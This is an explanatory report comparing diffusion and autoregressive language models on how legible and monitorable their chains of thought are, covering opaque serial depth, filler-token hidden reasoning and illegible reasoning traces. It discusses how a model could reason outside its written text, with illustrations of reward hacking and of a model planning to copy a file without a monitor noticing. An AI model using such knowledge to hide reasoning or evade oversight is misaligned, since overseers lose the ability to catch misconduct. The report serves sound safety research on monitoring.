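# Whether diffusion language models materially worsen the legibility of AI reasoning

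## What is a diffusion language model, and what makes reasoning legible?

A diffusion language model is an AI system that writes by drafting a whole block of text at once and then refining the draft over several passes. Most language models instead write one small piece of text at a time, from left to right, and never go back to change what they have written. Diffusion is already the main way to generate images, and since 2025 researchers have built text versions large enough to compare with ordinary language models of the same size. Much of their appeal is speed, because one pass can finalize many words.

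The method matters for AI safety because developers currently check many models by reading the reasoning those models write before they answer. Developers usually do this with the help of another model, looking for errors and misconduct. A model that works on a whole block of text in parallel might do more of its reasoning outside the text it outputs. Two common replies are that ordinary models also do a lot of hidden parallel work, and that some diffusion models carry only readable text from one pass to the next. Judging either reply requires some detail about how the two kinds of model compute.

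### How an autoregressive model writes

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The standard architecture for large language models is the transformer (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). In each layer of a transformer, attention lets the vector at one position take in information from other positions. One run through the whole stack is called a forward pass, and it produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

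An autoregressive model uses those probabilities to pick one token, adds it to the text and runs again. For a text of three tokens the arithmetic is

p(x₁, x₂, x₃) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂),

so each token depends on the tokens to its left and on nothing to its right. A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out, before or alongside its answer. Developers now train "reasoning models" specifically to produce long ones, because the extra writing improves results on hard problems.

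### Why safety researchers read chains of thought

The standard argument comes from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by about forty researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. It starts from how information moves through a transformer. Within a forward pass, information travels only from earlier layers to later ones. Attention lets a later position draw on vectors from earlier positions, but only vectors from lower layers, so a result can get back to the bottom of the stack only if the model writes it out as a token.

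Counting each layer as one step, a model with 50 layers can perform at most 50 steps that each depend on the one before without writing anything. A calculation that needs 500 such steps takes at least ten forward passes, so it has to go through written tokens at least nine times. Each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, far less than the vectors inside the network can hold.

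The chain of thought therefore serves as the model's working memory in long serial reasoning. Korbak and colleagues call this the necessity to think out loud, as distinct from a propensity to do so on tasks the model could manage silently. Necessity is a more reliable basis for monitoring, because training or awareness of being watched could weaken a propensity. But necessity helps only if the worst behaviour requires hard reasoning. They think this is likely for harms that require planning and evasion, such as a model copying its own weights to an outside server, but they leave the general question open.

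The argument also has a gap, which Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. It shows that some of the reasoning must appear as tokens, but not that people can understand those tokens or that all the relevant reasoning is there. A model could in principle give words private meanings. On their account, this is prevented because models learn from human text and mostly go on using words the way people do. In practice, reading models' reasoning has caught a good deal of misbehavior, because models that exploit a flaw in a test have often written something as blunt as "Let's hack" first. Among the developments that could end this, Korbak and colleagues list new architectures that use latent reasoning, which carries reasoning forward in vectors instead of text. Whether a diffusion model does this depends on what it passes from one step to the next.

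### How diffusion models write

All diffusion language models learn to restore real text that has been corrupted by varying amounts. To write new text, the model starts with a fully corrupted block, called the canvas, and restores it in a series of denoising steps. Each step runs one forward pass over the whole canvas and then updates its contents.

The simplest kind of corruption is blanking out tokens, which gives masked diffusion. The best-known example is LLaDA, described in *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). It has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and was trained from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. For each training text, the procedure draws a number t between 0 and 1, blanks each token with probability t, and scores the network on its guesses at the blanks. It divides the score by t so that heavily blanked texts do not dominate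 training. The network is a transformer whose attention is not limited to earlier words, so it can use the words on both sides of a blank when guessing.

A masked diffusion model can start from the weights of an ordinary autoregressive model. In *Dream 7B*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) retrained Qwen2.5 7B to fill in blanks in text, using 580 billion tokens. The two models have the same layers and size, so they differ mostly in their training and in how they generate text.

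For example, suppose a prompt asks how many pens there are in four packs of twelve. The canvas has eight positions, and each word counts as one token, as does the full stop. With four denoising steps, each step fills two positions.

| Canvas | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | □ | □ | □ | □ | □ | □ | □ | □ |
| After step 1 | □ | □ | □ | □ | □ | □ | pens | . |
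| After step 2 | □ | packs | of | □ | □ | □ | pens | . |
| After step 3 | □ | packs | of | □ | make | forty-eight | pens | . |
| After step 4 | Four | packs | of | twelve | make | forty-eight | pens | . |

In step 1, the network guesses a token for all eight positions. One of the update rules in Nie and colleagues keeps the guesses with the highest probability and blanks the rest, so here it keeps "pens" and the full stop and blanks the other six. Step 2 discards four of its six guesses, step 3 discards two of its four, and step 4 discards none. Nothing from a discarded guess reaches the next step. If the network had worked out "forty-eight" in step 1, it would have to work it out again in step 3. The canvas is therefore a token bottleneck, meaning that each step passes only readable tokens and blanks to the next.

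The model fills in "Forty-eight" before "Four" and "twelve", the numbers it comes from. The finished sentence looks like a calculation written from left to right, and a reader could learn the actual order only from a saved copy of the intermediate canvases.

Filling several positions at once can also cause errors, because the model chooses the tokens in each step independently of one another. After step 3, both "Four packs of twelve" and "Twelve packs of four" would fit, but sampling the two blanks separately can produce "Twelve packs of twelve". In the survey *Continuous diffusion language models*, Google DeepMind researcher Dieleman (2026) says this independence is why attempts to cut the number of steps tend to reach a limit. In basic masked diffusion, the mistake is also permanent, since a filled position stays fixed. Newer training methods relax that rule. For example, *Learn from Your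 Mistakes* (2026) describes a model that inserts corrective steps between the filling steps and can overwrite tokens it placed earlier.

In diffusion from random tokens, any token can change at any step. The corruption replaces words with arbitrary ones, so the canvas for the pens question might begin as "river seven of lamp blue under the packs", and no blanks mark unfinished positions. DiffusionGemma, an openly available model from Google DeepMind, works like this. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026), after each forward pass it keeps the tokens about which the network is fairly certain and replaces the others with new random ones. In the pens example, position 6 might hold "sixteen" after the second step (adding instead of multiplying) and "forty-eight" after the third, and the final text would contain only "forty-eight".

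DiffusionGemma differs from LLaDA in a second way, which may matter more for legibility. Along with the tokens, it passes a self-conditioning vector for each position to the next step. This vector is a numerical summary of the network's guesses there, and it lets the next step improve on an earlier estimate instead of starting over. Dieleman points out that a diffusion sampler without self-conditioning has no hidden memory, because only the visible canvas carries over between steps. With self-conditioning, the canvas no longer shows everything the model carries over.

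Continuous diffusion goes further and uses no tokens in its intermediate states. The procedure converts each word to a vector and adds random noise. A little noise might make "cat" hard to tell from "dog" but still easy to tell from "umbrella". The model then refines the vectors and converts them to tokens only at the end, often by choosing the nearest word, so a log of its intermediate states would contain numbers instead of text.

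This approach was popular in 2022 but had almost vanished by 2024. Dieleman tentatively suggests that one cause was a 2023 measurement in which a continuous model trained 64 times less efficiently than an autoregressive one. The approach returned in 2026, mainly because developers can compress a continuous model's many small steps into a few large ones more easily than they can a token-based model's. LLaDA, Dream and DiffusionGemma all keep tokens on the canvas, so evidence that they are readable would not necessarily apply to continuous models.

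### From one canvas to the next

A canvas has a fixed length, 256 tokens in DiffusionGemma, and a chain of thought is often much longer, so the model generates one canvas at a time. After finishing a canvas, it adds the tokens to the prompt and starts a new canvas from random tokens, with the self-conditioning vectors reset to zero. The instruction-following version of LLaDA can do something similar by dividing its answer into blocks and filling them from left to right.

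A late word can influence an early one within a canvas, but a later canvas can never alter an earlier one, so Engels and colleagues describe the reasoning between canvases as autoregressive. A chain of thought of 5,120 tokens would fill 20 of DiffusionGemma's canvases, and only finished text passes from one canvas to the next. The argument from working memory applies at those points just as it does for an ordinary model. However, an autoregressive model commits to one token after every forward pass, while DiffusionGemma commits to 256 after a series of passes. How much unreadable computation DiffusionGemma can do before it commits to a canvas (its opaque serial depth) depends on whether the states in between count as readable.

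### Legibility, coverage, faithfulness and monitorability

"Unreadable" reasoning can mean several things. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) separates two of them and scores each from 0 to 4. Legibility is whether a human can read and follow the reasoning as written. Gibberish and text in a language other than the prompt's both score 0, but confused reasoning can score 4 if a reader can follow it. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. Text scores 4 if someone with the user's expertise could reach the answer without adding any non-trivial step, and 0 if it is only filler.

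The two scores are independent. For example, a complete proof in a script that the user cannot read has full coverage and no legibility. Emmons and colleagues had a language model grade five reasoning models from 2025, only on hard problems that those models had solved. Every model scored above 97% on legibility and above 95% on coverage, so a diffusion model would have to score very high to match them. These scores measure default behaviour, and would not detect a model that was trying to mislead its reader.

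Faithfulness is a more demanding standard, which written reasoning meets only if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Nobody can measure it directly, since that would require a full account of what the network computes. Monitorability is less demanding. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) adopts Guan and colleagues' definition of it as "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions". The property might be whether a hint swayed the answer, whether the model used a certain theorem, or whether it cheated on a coding task. Monitorability therefore depends on the text, the monitor and the property being predicted. A chain of thought can give a monitor useful evidence even when it does not faithfully explain the answer, as *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) notes.

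One of the test problems in Emmons and colleagues was to balance a redox reaction, a chemical equation in which electrons move between substances. In an invented variation, the model opens a file containing the answer key, copies the electron counts from it, and works out the rest itself. The monitor has to determine whether the model opened the key. Each chain of thought below lacks exactly one of the four properties.

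| What the model wrote | Legible | Full coverage | Faithful | Monitorable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A complete and true account, in an encoding that the monitor can decode but a human reader cannot | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "I took the electron counts from the key and balanced the rest", with no working | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A full derivation from scratch, then "I opened the key and it agrees" | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
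| A complete and true account of many pages, mentioning the key once, where a weak monitor misses it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The fear about diffusion mostly concerns the second column. Engels and colleagues report that DiffusionGemma's chains of thought look much like those of ordinary models, so problems are unlikely to start with legibility in the narrow sense. The danger is that a chain of thought could be in clear English but leave out a step that happened on the canvas and then disappeared. That could hurt monitorability if a monitor needed the missing step.

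Autoregressive models also leave influences on their answers out of their chain of thought, even when they need it to answer correctly. Bürger and colleagues gave models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families difficult medical cases and kept those in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a chain of thought. Then they removed facts about the patient one at a time and measured how much less often the model answered correctly. If a model is right 50% of the time with a fact and 40% without it, at least a fifth of its correct answers depended on that fact. By this method, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers and one clinical attribute influenced at least 24%, but the chains of thought almost never mentioned the influence.

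Their explanation is that a model may need the text for one part of a task and not for another. For example, it might need to write out the conversion of laboratory values, then take the patient's age into account within a single forward pass. This qualifies the argument of Korbak and colleagues but doesn't overturn it, since the influence omitted from the text could require little serial reasoning. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to succeed when a property requires enough consecutive forward passes of its own.

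### What counts as a material loss

Ordinary models aren't fully transparent, so it would be unfair to require that of diffusion models. This report uses its own test, which compares a diffusion model with an autoregressive model of similar size and ability. A loss of legibility is material if someone reading the diffusion model's finished text, or its logged intermediate states, would miss reasoning that the autoregressive model would have shown.

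Similar ability matters because a weaker model may write less detailed or more confused reasoning whether or not it uses diffusion. The closest match among the suitable pairs is DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 26B A4B, the autoregressive model it was adapted from. Dream 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, the model it was adapted from, score 69.5 and 71.9 on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. LLaDA 8B and Meta's LLaMA3 8B have nearly equal MMLU scores, at 65.9 and 65.4, but they were trained on different data, and LLaMA3 is clearly ahead on MBPP, one of the two standard coding tests, by 47.4 to 38.2.

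The test names two readers because a user usually has only the finished text, whereas a developer can save every canvas. In the earlier example, a diffusion model put "sixteen" on its canvas and then replaced it with "forty-eight". If an autoregressive model of the same ability would have written "sixteen" and then corrected it in its output, the diffusion model's user has lost information that a developer with the saved canvases still has. If the autoregressive model would have worked out "forty-eight" inside a forward pass and written only that, neither reader is worse off. If the only trace of "sixteen" were in a vector, the developer couldn't read it either until someone found a way to turn that vector back into words.

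## Do autoregressive models hide just as much parallel reasoning?

Whether diffusion costs a reader anything depends on what an autoregressive model of similar ability would have written instead. People who worry about diffusion usually assume that it would have written more. Their argument has four steps:

1. A diffusion model settles many tokens in one forward pass.
2. The work that settles them happens in activations (the vectors a network computes along the way) or in drafts that later steps overwrite.
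3. An autoregressive model would have had to write that work down.
4. So less of a diffusion model's reasoning is in its text.

Diffusion models are designed to generate many tokens at once, and they clearly use activations and drafts to do it. But autoregressive models also do a lot of computation in each forward pass that never appears as text, so it is doubtful that they would have had to write the same work down. Researchers have started to measure how much of this hidden computation they do.

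### Who worries about diffusion, and why

When Google showed a diffusion model in May 2025, the AI safety researcher Peter Barnett remarked that there was no clear way to get a faithful chain of thought from a diffusion model. Google's *Gemini Diffusion* (2025) describes the experimental model, which turns random noise into text or code significantly faster than the company's fastest model at the time, with equal coding performance. DiffusionGemma partly resolves Barnett's concern, since its chains of thought look much like an autoregressive model's. It is still uncertain whether they are faithful, but this is also true of any autoregressive model's chains of thought.

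Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) give a fuller case in an aside in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. The paper, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, is mostly about how to count the steps a model can take without writing anything readable. They suspect that diffusion will produce "substantially less-legible reasoning" than an autoregressive chain of thought, both because a diffusion model reasons over the whole text at once instead of word by word and because its intermediate states will probably look garbled. They expect the gap to widen if developers apply a lot of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. They also think a model that outputs a huge number of tokens in parallel might learn to express itself in ways that people find hard to track, even if every token is an ordinary word.

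They offer this as a suspicion, and their measure of depth doesn't reflect it. They group LLaDA and Dream with ordinary models, because only tokens pass from one denoising step to the next, and treat DiffusionGemma as much deeper because of its self-conditioning vectors. They also sketch a stricter rule, under which a model would count as shallow only if each forward pass produced little text. A sentence at a time seems fine to them, and 10,000 tokens seems concerning. DiffusionGemma's 256-token canvas, or roughly ten sentences, falls in between. They left this rule out of their main definition because they didn't expect it to matter much. They also mention the opposing argument that a model limited to a few tokens at a time has more incentive to pack hidden meaning into each one.

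Several of these reasons are about how readable the drafts are, which matters to a developer who reads saved canvases, but a user never sees a garbled draft. The point about reasoning over the whole text is closer to the four-step argument, and it is persuasive only if autoregressive models do much less of this reasoning.

### How one forward pass works on many things at once

An autoregressive model's computation forms a grid, with one column per token and one row per layer. Each cell can use only cells in lower rows, from its own column or columns to its left.

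When the model reads a prompt, it computes every column at the same time. With 50 layers and a prompt of 1,000 tokens, a single forward pass fills 50,000 cells. Each token the model then writes adds one column on the right. The model doesn't recompute the older columns, because it stores vectors called keys and values for each cell. Attention compares the new column with the stored keys to identify relevant earlier cells, then takes information from their values.

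A result computed early in the text can therefore reach a much later token without appearing in between. Suppose an autoregressive model answers the earlier question about pens with "Four packs of twelve make forty-eight pens." The network may have worked out forty-eight in the last column of the prompt, while it was choosing "Four" as the first word. The column that produces the number can then look up that result. Someone reading the sentence can't tell whether the calculation happened before the first word or just before the number.

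A transformer learns during training to compute things before it needs them. Sheffield and colleagues note that training constantly adjusts the middle layers so that their vectors are more useful to later tokens.

The grid for a masked diffusion model has the same form, except that each column can also use the columns to its right.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

The best-known example of hidden planning comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The paper used circuit tracing, a technique that breaks a model's activations into features, each corresponding roughly to a concept, and follows how the features influence one another.

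In one prompt, the model had to write a second line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Anthropic's researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the first word of the second line. Anthropic writes that they had guessed the model was going word by word, without much forethought. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

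These interventions show that the planned word influenced the rest of the line. The model chose its ending at least six words early and wrote nothing about the choice, so an autoregressive model doesn't have to write such work down.

A diffusion model could be easier to read here. It might put "rabbit" on the canvas first and then fill in the words leading up to it, and anyone with the saved canvases could then see the plan. Anthropic needed a specialized technique to find the same plan in an autoregressive model.

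Lindsey and colleagues also traced a short chain of reasoning. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and combined them with features for capitals to get Austin. Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to Sacramento, so the model was using an intermediate result that it never wrote. Both examples come from individual prompts, so they show that hidden steps happen but not how often. Neither example needs more than a few steps.

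### Answering without a chain of thought

A simple way to measure hidden reasoning is to make a model answer immediately and see which questions it still gets right. Early results were mixed. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts so that they couldn't have memorized the answers to questions that combined those facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one.

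In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, one of Sheffield's co-authors, tested newer models on real facts. Each question chains several lookups, or hops, and each hop needs the answer to the one before. One three-hop question asks for the day of the month on which the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in (1900 + the atomic number of lanthanum) was born. Lanthanum's atomic number is 57, Albert Camus won the prize in 1957, and he was born on November 7. Gemini 3 Pro can answer "7" without writing any of these steps.

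In half of the conditions below, Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, as filler unrelated to the answer.

| Model | Two hops | Two hops, with filler | Three hops | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

Guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. The much older GPT-4 scored 9.7% on two hops and 3.9% on three, and every model was at or near chance on four hops. But Claude Opus 4.5 got 96.8% of the whole set right when it could write out its reasoning.

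The Gemini figures are less certain than the others. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off, so Greenblatt used a workaround and counted any reply that included reasoning as wrong. Greenblatt thinks there is a bit less than a 10% chance that unreported reasoning substantially inflated the results. These models are from 2025, and Greenblatt expects the ability to keep improving.

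*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler tokens than without them, but that a transformer trained to use filler did as well with it as with a chain of thought on certain tasks. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, found that many newer models benefit from filler without any such training. The main test used 907 fairly easy competition math problems, and the model had to reply with just a number. Adding the numbers 1 to 300 after the problem raised Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51%. Repeating the problem five times had the same effect, as did adding 300 words of dummy Latin text. On generated arithmetic problems, adding the numbers 1 to 100 raised the score from 47% to 59%.

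The extra tokens themselves seem to matter. In response to a reader, Greenblatt tested whether just mentioning extra thinking space helps, perhaps by making the model treat the problem more seriously. When Opus 4.5 was promised filler but not given any, it scored 45.8%, almost the same as in the ordinary test without filler.

A reader's comment on Redwood Research's blog explains how filler tokens after a question can help a model answer it. The network can do more work on the question at the filler positions, and the position that produces the answer then reads the results from their keys and values. Filler placed before the question couldn't help in this way, since no position can use tokens that come after it. The visible text is just "1 2 3" and so on, so a person reading it would learn nothing about what the network was computing there.

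Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 estimate how long each problem would take a typical qualifier for the AIME, a difficult American math exam for high school students. With five repeats of the problem and no written reasoning, the model solved about half of the problems estimated to take three to four minutes. Repeating the problem increased the length of the problems it could solve at that rate by a factor of about 1.3. A few minutes of a strong student's math is a lot to do silently, but models can do far more when they write. With written reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the same dataset.

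The ability to do this hidden work also varies between autoregressive models. GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 gained nothing from filler on these problems, and Claude Opus 3 was the first model to benefit measurably from filler or repeats.

### Autoregressive chains of thought can be illegible too

People can't follow some autoregressive models' reasoning even when it is written down. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* examines 14 models and finds that R1 and R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and QwQ, from Alibaba, often mix nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, then return to coherent language in the final answer. Claude models were noticeably more legible.

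The garbled text seems to help the models. Cutting off the reasoning at a legibility threshold reduced accuracy by 53%. The paper considers several explanations, including hidden messages, leftover tokens that no longer serve a purpose, and accidents of training. Leftover tokens alone would not easily explain such a large drop in accuracy. The reasoning also became less legible as questions got harder, and larger models tended to be less legible than smaller ones trained the same way.

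This is much worse than the near-perfect legibility that Emmons and colleagues found in other models on problems those models had solved. The choice of baseline therefore matters a lot, because a diffusion model might be less legible than a Claude model but about as legible as R1-Zero.

Sheffield and colleagues expect heavy reinforcement learning to make diffusion models harder to read, but it seems to have done the same to some autoregressive models. Their argument holds only if the effect is larger for diffusion models, and a fair test would give both kinds of model the same training. They do think garbled text will be easier to fix in a model that still has to pass its reasoning through tokens. A developer can see the garbling and change the training that produced it.

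### Width and depth

The evidence so far shows that an autoregressive model doesn't have to write down everything it works out. It doesn't show that autoregressive and diffusion models hide equal amounts of reasoning, because none of these experiments tested a diffusion model and "amount" could mean either width or depth. Width is how much a model can work on at once. Depth is how many steps it can take in a row, each depending on the last, before it has to produce something readable. In the grid, width is the number of columns, and the number of rows limits depth.

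In a model with 50 layers, 300 filler tokens make the grid wider, adding 15,000 cells, but the longest chain from bottom to top is still 50 layers. Greenblatt also notes that filler can help with problems that need many steps but can't remove the limit set by the number of layers. Filler might help by giving the network more chances to complete each lookup in the early layers, though the experiments don't settle this.

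Two forecasting questions that Leo Gao set in 2023 show the difference. The first was whether models would be able to add the atomic number of uranium to Euler's age at death without a chain of thought. A model can look up 92 and 76 at the same time and add them to get 168. The second was whether models would be able to name the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The model has to get 82 before it can look up lead. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 answered the first question correctly in all 128 attempts and the second in none of 128. Gemini 3 Pro also got the first right every time, but it got the second right only 20% of the time without filler and 80% with it.

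The pattern held on larger sets of similar questions. With the problem repeated five times, Opus 4.5 got 86% right when it had to add two facts, but only 7% when it then had to name the matching element. Gemini 3 Pro, with filler, dropped from 89% to 36%. The extra dependent step lowered accuracy far more than one might expect, given how easily these models look up an element. Models were also better at adding several facts than at chaining the same number, although Greenblatt had expected a larger difference.

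The number of hops a model can complete in one pass is not fixed. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts into the prompt and repeated both the tables and the problem, Opus 4.5 solved every two- and three-hop problem and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. Recalling an obscure fact probably uses more layers than finding a matching entry in a table. A model may fit more steps into one pass when the material is more familiar.

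Depth matters more than width for hidden planning because the steps of a plan depend on one another. Suppose a model is trying to copy a file without a monitor noticing. It has to predict what the log would show if it used the obvious command, think of another method if that looks suspicious, predict the log for the new method, and decide how to describe what it did. Extra width would let it compare ten methods at once, but it couldn't judge the consequences of a method before thinking of that method. If each step took ten layers, a model with 50 layers could take five steps before it had to write a token.

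A model that does an enormous amount in parallel may still need to write out intermediate results when a task has many dependent steps. Sheffield and colleagues note that complexity theorists, who study how much computation problems require, believe that modest amounts of extra width generally can't replace much depth. Enough width can replace depth in principle, because a network could store the answer to every possible input and look it up in a few steps. But for an input of only 100 bits, such a table would need about 10³⁰ entries.

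Width alone can still hide things that matter. In the medical cases from Bürger and colleagues, for example, a patient's sex could affect a diagnosis without a long calculation and without appearing in the chain of thought. A decision to cheat might not need a long calculation either. In a reply to a reader, Greenblatt adds that a misaligned model would probably be working with closely associated information, whereas the test questions chain together unrelated facts. Poor scores on four-hop questions are therefore weak evidence that a model couldn't reason through four steps toward something harmful without writing them down.

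The depth of autoregressive models isn't fixed either. A looped transformer runs some or all of its layers several times before it produces a token, and running the whole stack three times would triple the depth. Sheffield and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is substantially less monitorable than the company's earlier models. They think extra depth may have contributed, but the cause is unclear. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If leading autoregressive models become much deeper, switching to diffusion will lose less legibility.

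### What a canvas adds

Diffusion models clearly do more computation in parallel. To write 256 tokens, an autoregressive model processes 256 new token positions, one in each forward pass. A diffusion model with a 256-token canvas and 20 denoising steps processes all 256 positions in every step, or 5,120 in total. By this count, it does 20 times as much computation for the same amount of text. In a model like LLaDA, much of that is repetition, because the model has to redo the guesses it discards, but the claim that autoregressive models do "just as much" parallel work is still hard to defend.

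The blanks on a canvas also resemble filler tokens, because they contain no information about the problem but the network can use their columns for computation. Blanks may help a diffusion model more than the 300 filler tokens helped Opus 4.5, which gained only about six percentage points on competition math. Masked diffusion models are trained with blanks throughout, and *Let's Think Dot by Dot* found that training can make otherwise empty tokens much more useful.

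On some tasks, though, the left-to-right order makes an autoregressive model hide more. Suppose a model has to fill in a sudoku grid and output only the solution. An autoregressive model must start with the first empty cell. If that cell's value depends on most of the others, the model has to solve much of the puzzle internally before it writes anything. A diffusion model can fill in the easy cells first and use them to work out the harder ones, so its saved canvases would show partial progress that the autoregressive model never wrote. If the autoregressive model could write a chain of thought first, the diffusion model's advantage would shrink or disappear.

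Whether diffusion also adds depth depends on what passes between steps. Dream 7B has as many layers as Qwen2.5 7B, so a single pass is no deeper. If only tokens and blanks pass to the next step, each chain of unreadable computation ends when the step does. A long calculation would still have to go through readable tokens, just as in an autoregressive model. In basic masked diffusion, those tokens also stay in the finished text, although the text doesn't show the order in which the model wrote them. For this kind of model, the comparison with autoregressive models removes most of the reason to worry about hidden planning.

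This argument is weaker for diffusion models that also pass vectors between denoising steps. If these self-conditioning vectors carry an unfinished calculation from one step to the next, twenty steps of 50 layers could form a single chain of up to 1,000 layers. In an ordinary 50-layer autoregressive model, the longest unreadable chain is 50 layers, however many columns the model has. Evidence that Claude plans a rhyme or that Gemini can chain three facts doesn't show that a chain of 1,000 layers would be equally harmless.

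## How much can a diffusion model compute between readable states?

Counting layers gives only a rough idea of how far a model can reason without writing anything readable, because architectures differ in what a layer contains. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes measuring opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest calculation a model can do without passing through a state that people can read. This measure works for both diffusion and autoregressive models.

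### Opaque serial depth

The method treats a network as a circuit, in which wires connect simple operations called gates. A gate can combine two numbers, such as by adding or multiplying them, or apply a function to one number. Because many gates can work at the same time, a circuit's depth counts only the gates on the longest path from an input to an output.

Adding up a list of numbers takes several steps, because each gate can add only two at a time. Four numbers take two steps, one to add them in pairs and one to add the two results. A list of n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up, so 1,000 numbers take only ten.

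Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a tiny network with one input, two layers of four units each and one output:

- Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function, which takes 2 steps.
- Each unit in the second layer multiplies its four inputs by weights (1 step), adds the results (2 steps) and applies the function (1 step), which makes 4.
- The output unit multiplies and adds but applies no function, which takes 3 steps.

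The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. With 1,000 units in each layer instead of four, it would rise only to 25, so width has little effect on this measure.

For a language model, the researcher also marks the points in the circuit that people can read. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through the circuit without passing through a marked point. In an autoregressive model, every written token is marked, so the depth is that of one forward pass, however long the text.

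Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated by hand a depth of 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, and 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 steps to the smaller model's depth, which attention needs to add up numbers from more tokens. These figures are all upper bounds, since someone might find a shallower circuit that computes the same thing. The definition limits the circuit's size to rule out gigantic lookup tables. The researchers also released software that calculates the depth automatically, with results about 28% higher than their hand calculations.

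### When only tokens pass between steps

In a model like LLaDA, each denoising step turns one sequence of tokens and blanks into another. If those tokens count as readable, no computation between readable states lasts longer than one step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that such a model's depth between readable states is that of one forward pass, whether it takes 4 steps or 400. This is a precise version of the reply that some diffusion models pass only readable text from one step to the next.

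They treat a half-finished canvas as readable because of how these models are trained. The network usually restores corrupted human text in a single step, so every step learns to produce something like human text. They think the resulting canvases are more likely to be readable than reasoning models' chains of thought, because reinforcement learning has also pushed those toward whatever helps solve problems. The argument depends on training one step at a time. If a developer trained a model through several steps at once and scored only the last canvas, the earlier ones could come to hold information in a form that only the model can use. Reinforcement learning on a diffusion model's final answers could have a similar effect.

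A user sees only the finished text. In basic masked diffusion, filled positions stay fixed, so every intermediate canvas is that text with some words blanked out. The user therefore sees everything that passed from step to step except the order in which it appeared.

Saving the order takes very little space. For the sentence about pens, it is enough to note the step in which each token appeared:

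Four (4) packs (2) of (2) twelve (4) make (3) forty-eight (3) pens (1) . (1)

These eight numbers are enough to rebuild every canvas. For 256 tokens and 16 steps, the same record would fit in 128 bytes. It would also be informative, because the order in which these models fill positions varies with the kind of task, the stage of reasoning and whether the answer is correct, according to *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

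The token bottleneck is much wider in a diffusion model than in an autoregressive one. An autoregressive model adds one token, or at most about 17 bits, per forward pass. A masked diffusion model that fills 256 positions in 16 steps adds 16 tokens per pass on average. A model that can rewrite every position can produce 256 new tokens, or about 4,350 bits, per pass. Over 16 steps, a developer would have 4,096 tokens of drafts to read for every 256 tokens of finished text.

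Someone can read every draft and still be unable to follow the reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a draft containing "The answer is 8" followed by one containing "The answer is 7". A reader can tell that the model's best guess changed, but not why. In an ordinary chain of thought, the reason would often be in the text, because models imitate the way people explain themselves. The measure of depth doesn't capture this difference.

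A token bottleneck also doesn't limit the depth of a single step. In *Looped Diffusion Language Models*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) loop some of a masked diffusion model's layers within each denoising step. In a 12-layer version, two layers can run 12 times each, so a step passes through 34 layers in total. The method raised scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, by up to 8.5 percentage points, so developers have a reason to use it. But autoregressive models can use looping too, so this extra depth isn't specific to diffusion.

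### Fewer steps, but not always less text

A model that fills many positions at once can finish some problems in far fewer steps than a chain of thought. The theory of masked diffusion suggests that whether it also writes down less of its working depends on its ability to erase what it has written.

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and someone swaps pairs of cups 1,024 times. A model using a chain of thought can track the ball by writing down its position after each swap, which takes about 1,024 steps. A masked diffusion model could work out the combined effect of every two neighboring swaps in one step, then of every four, then of every eight, and so on, until it has the answer after ten steps.

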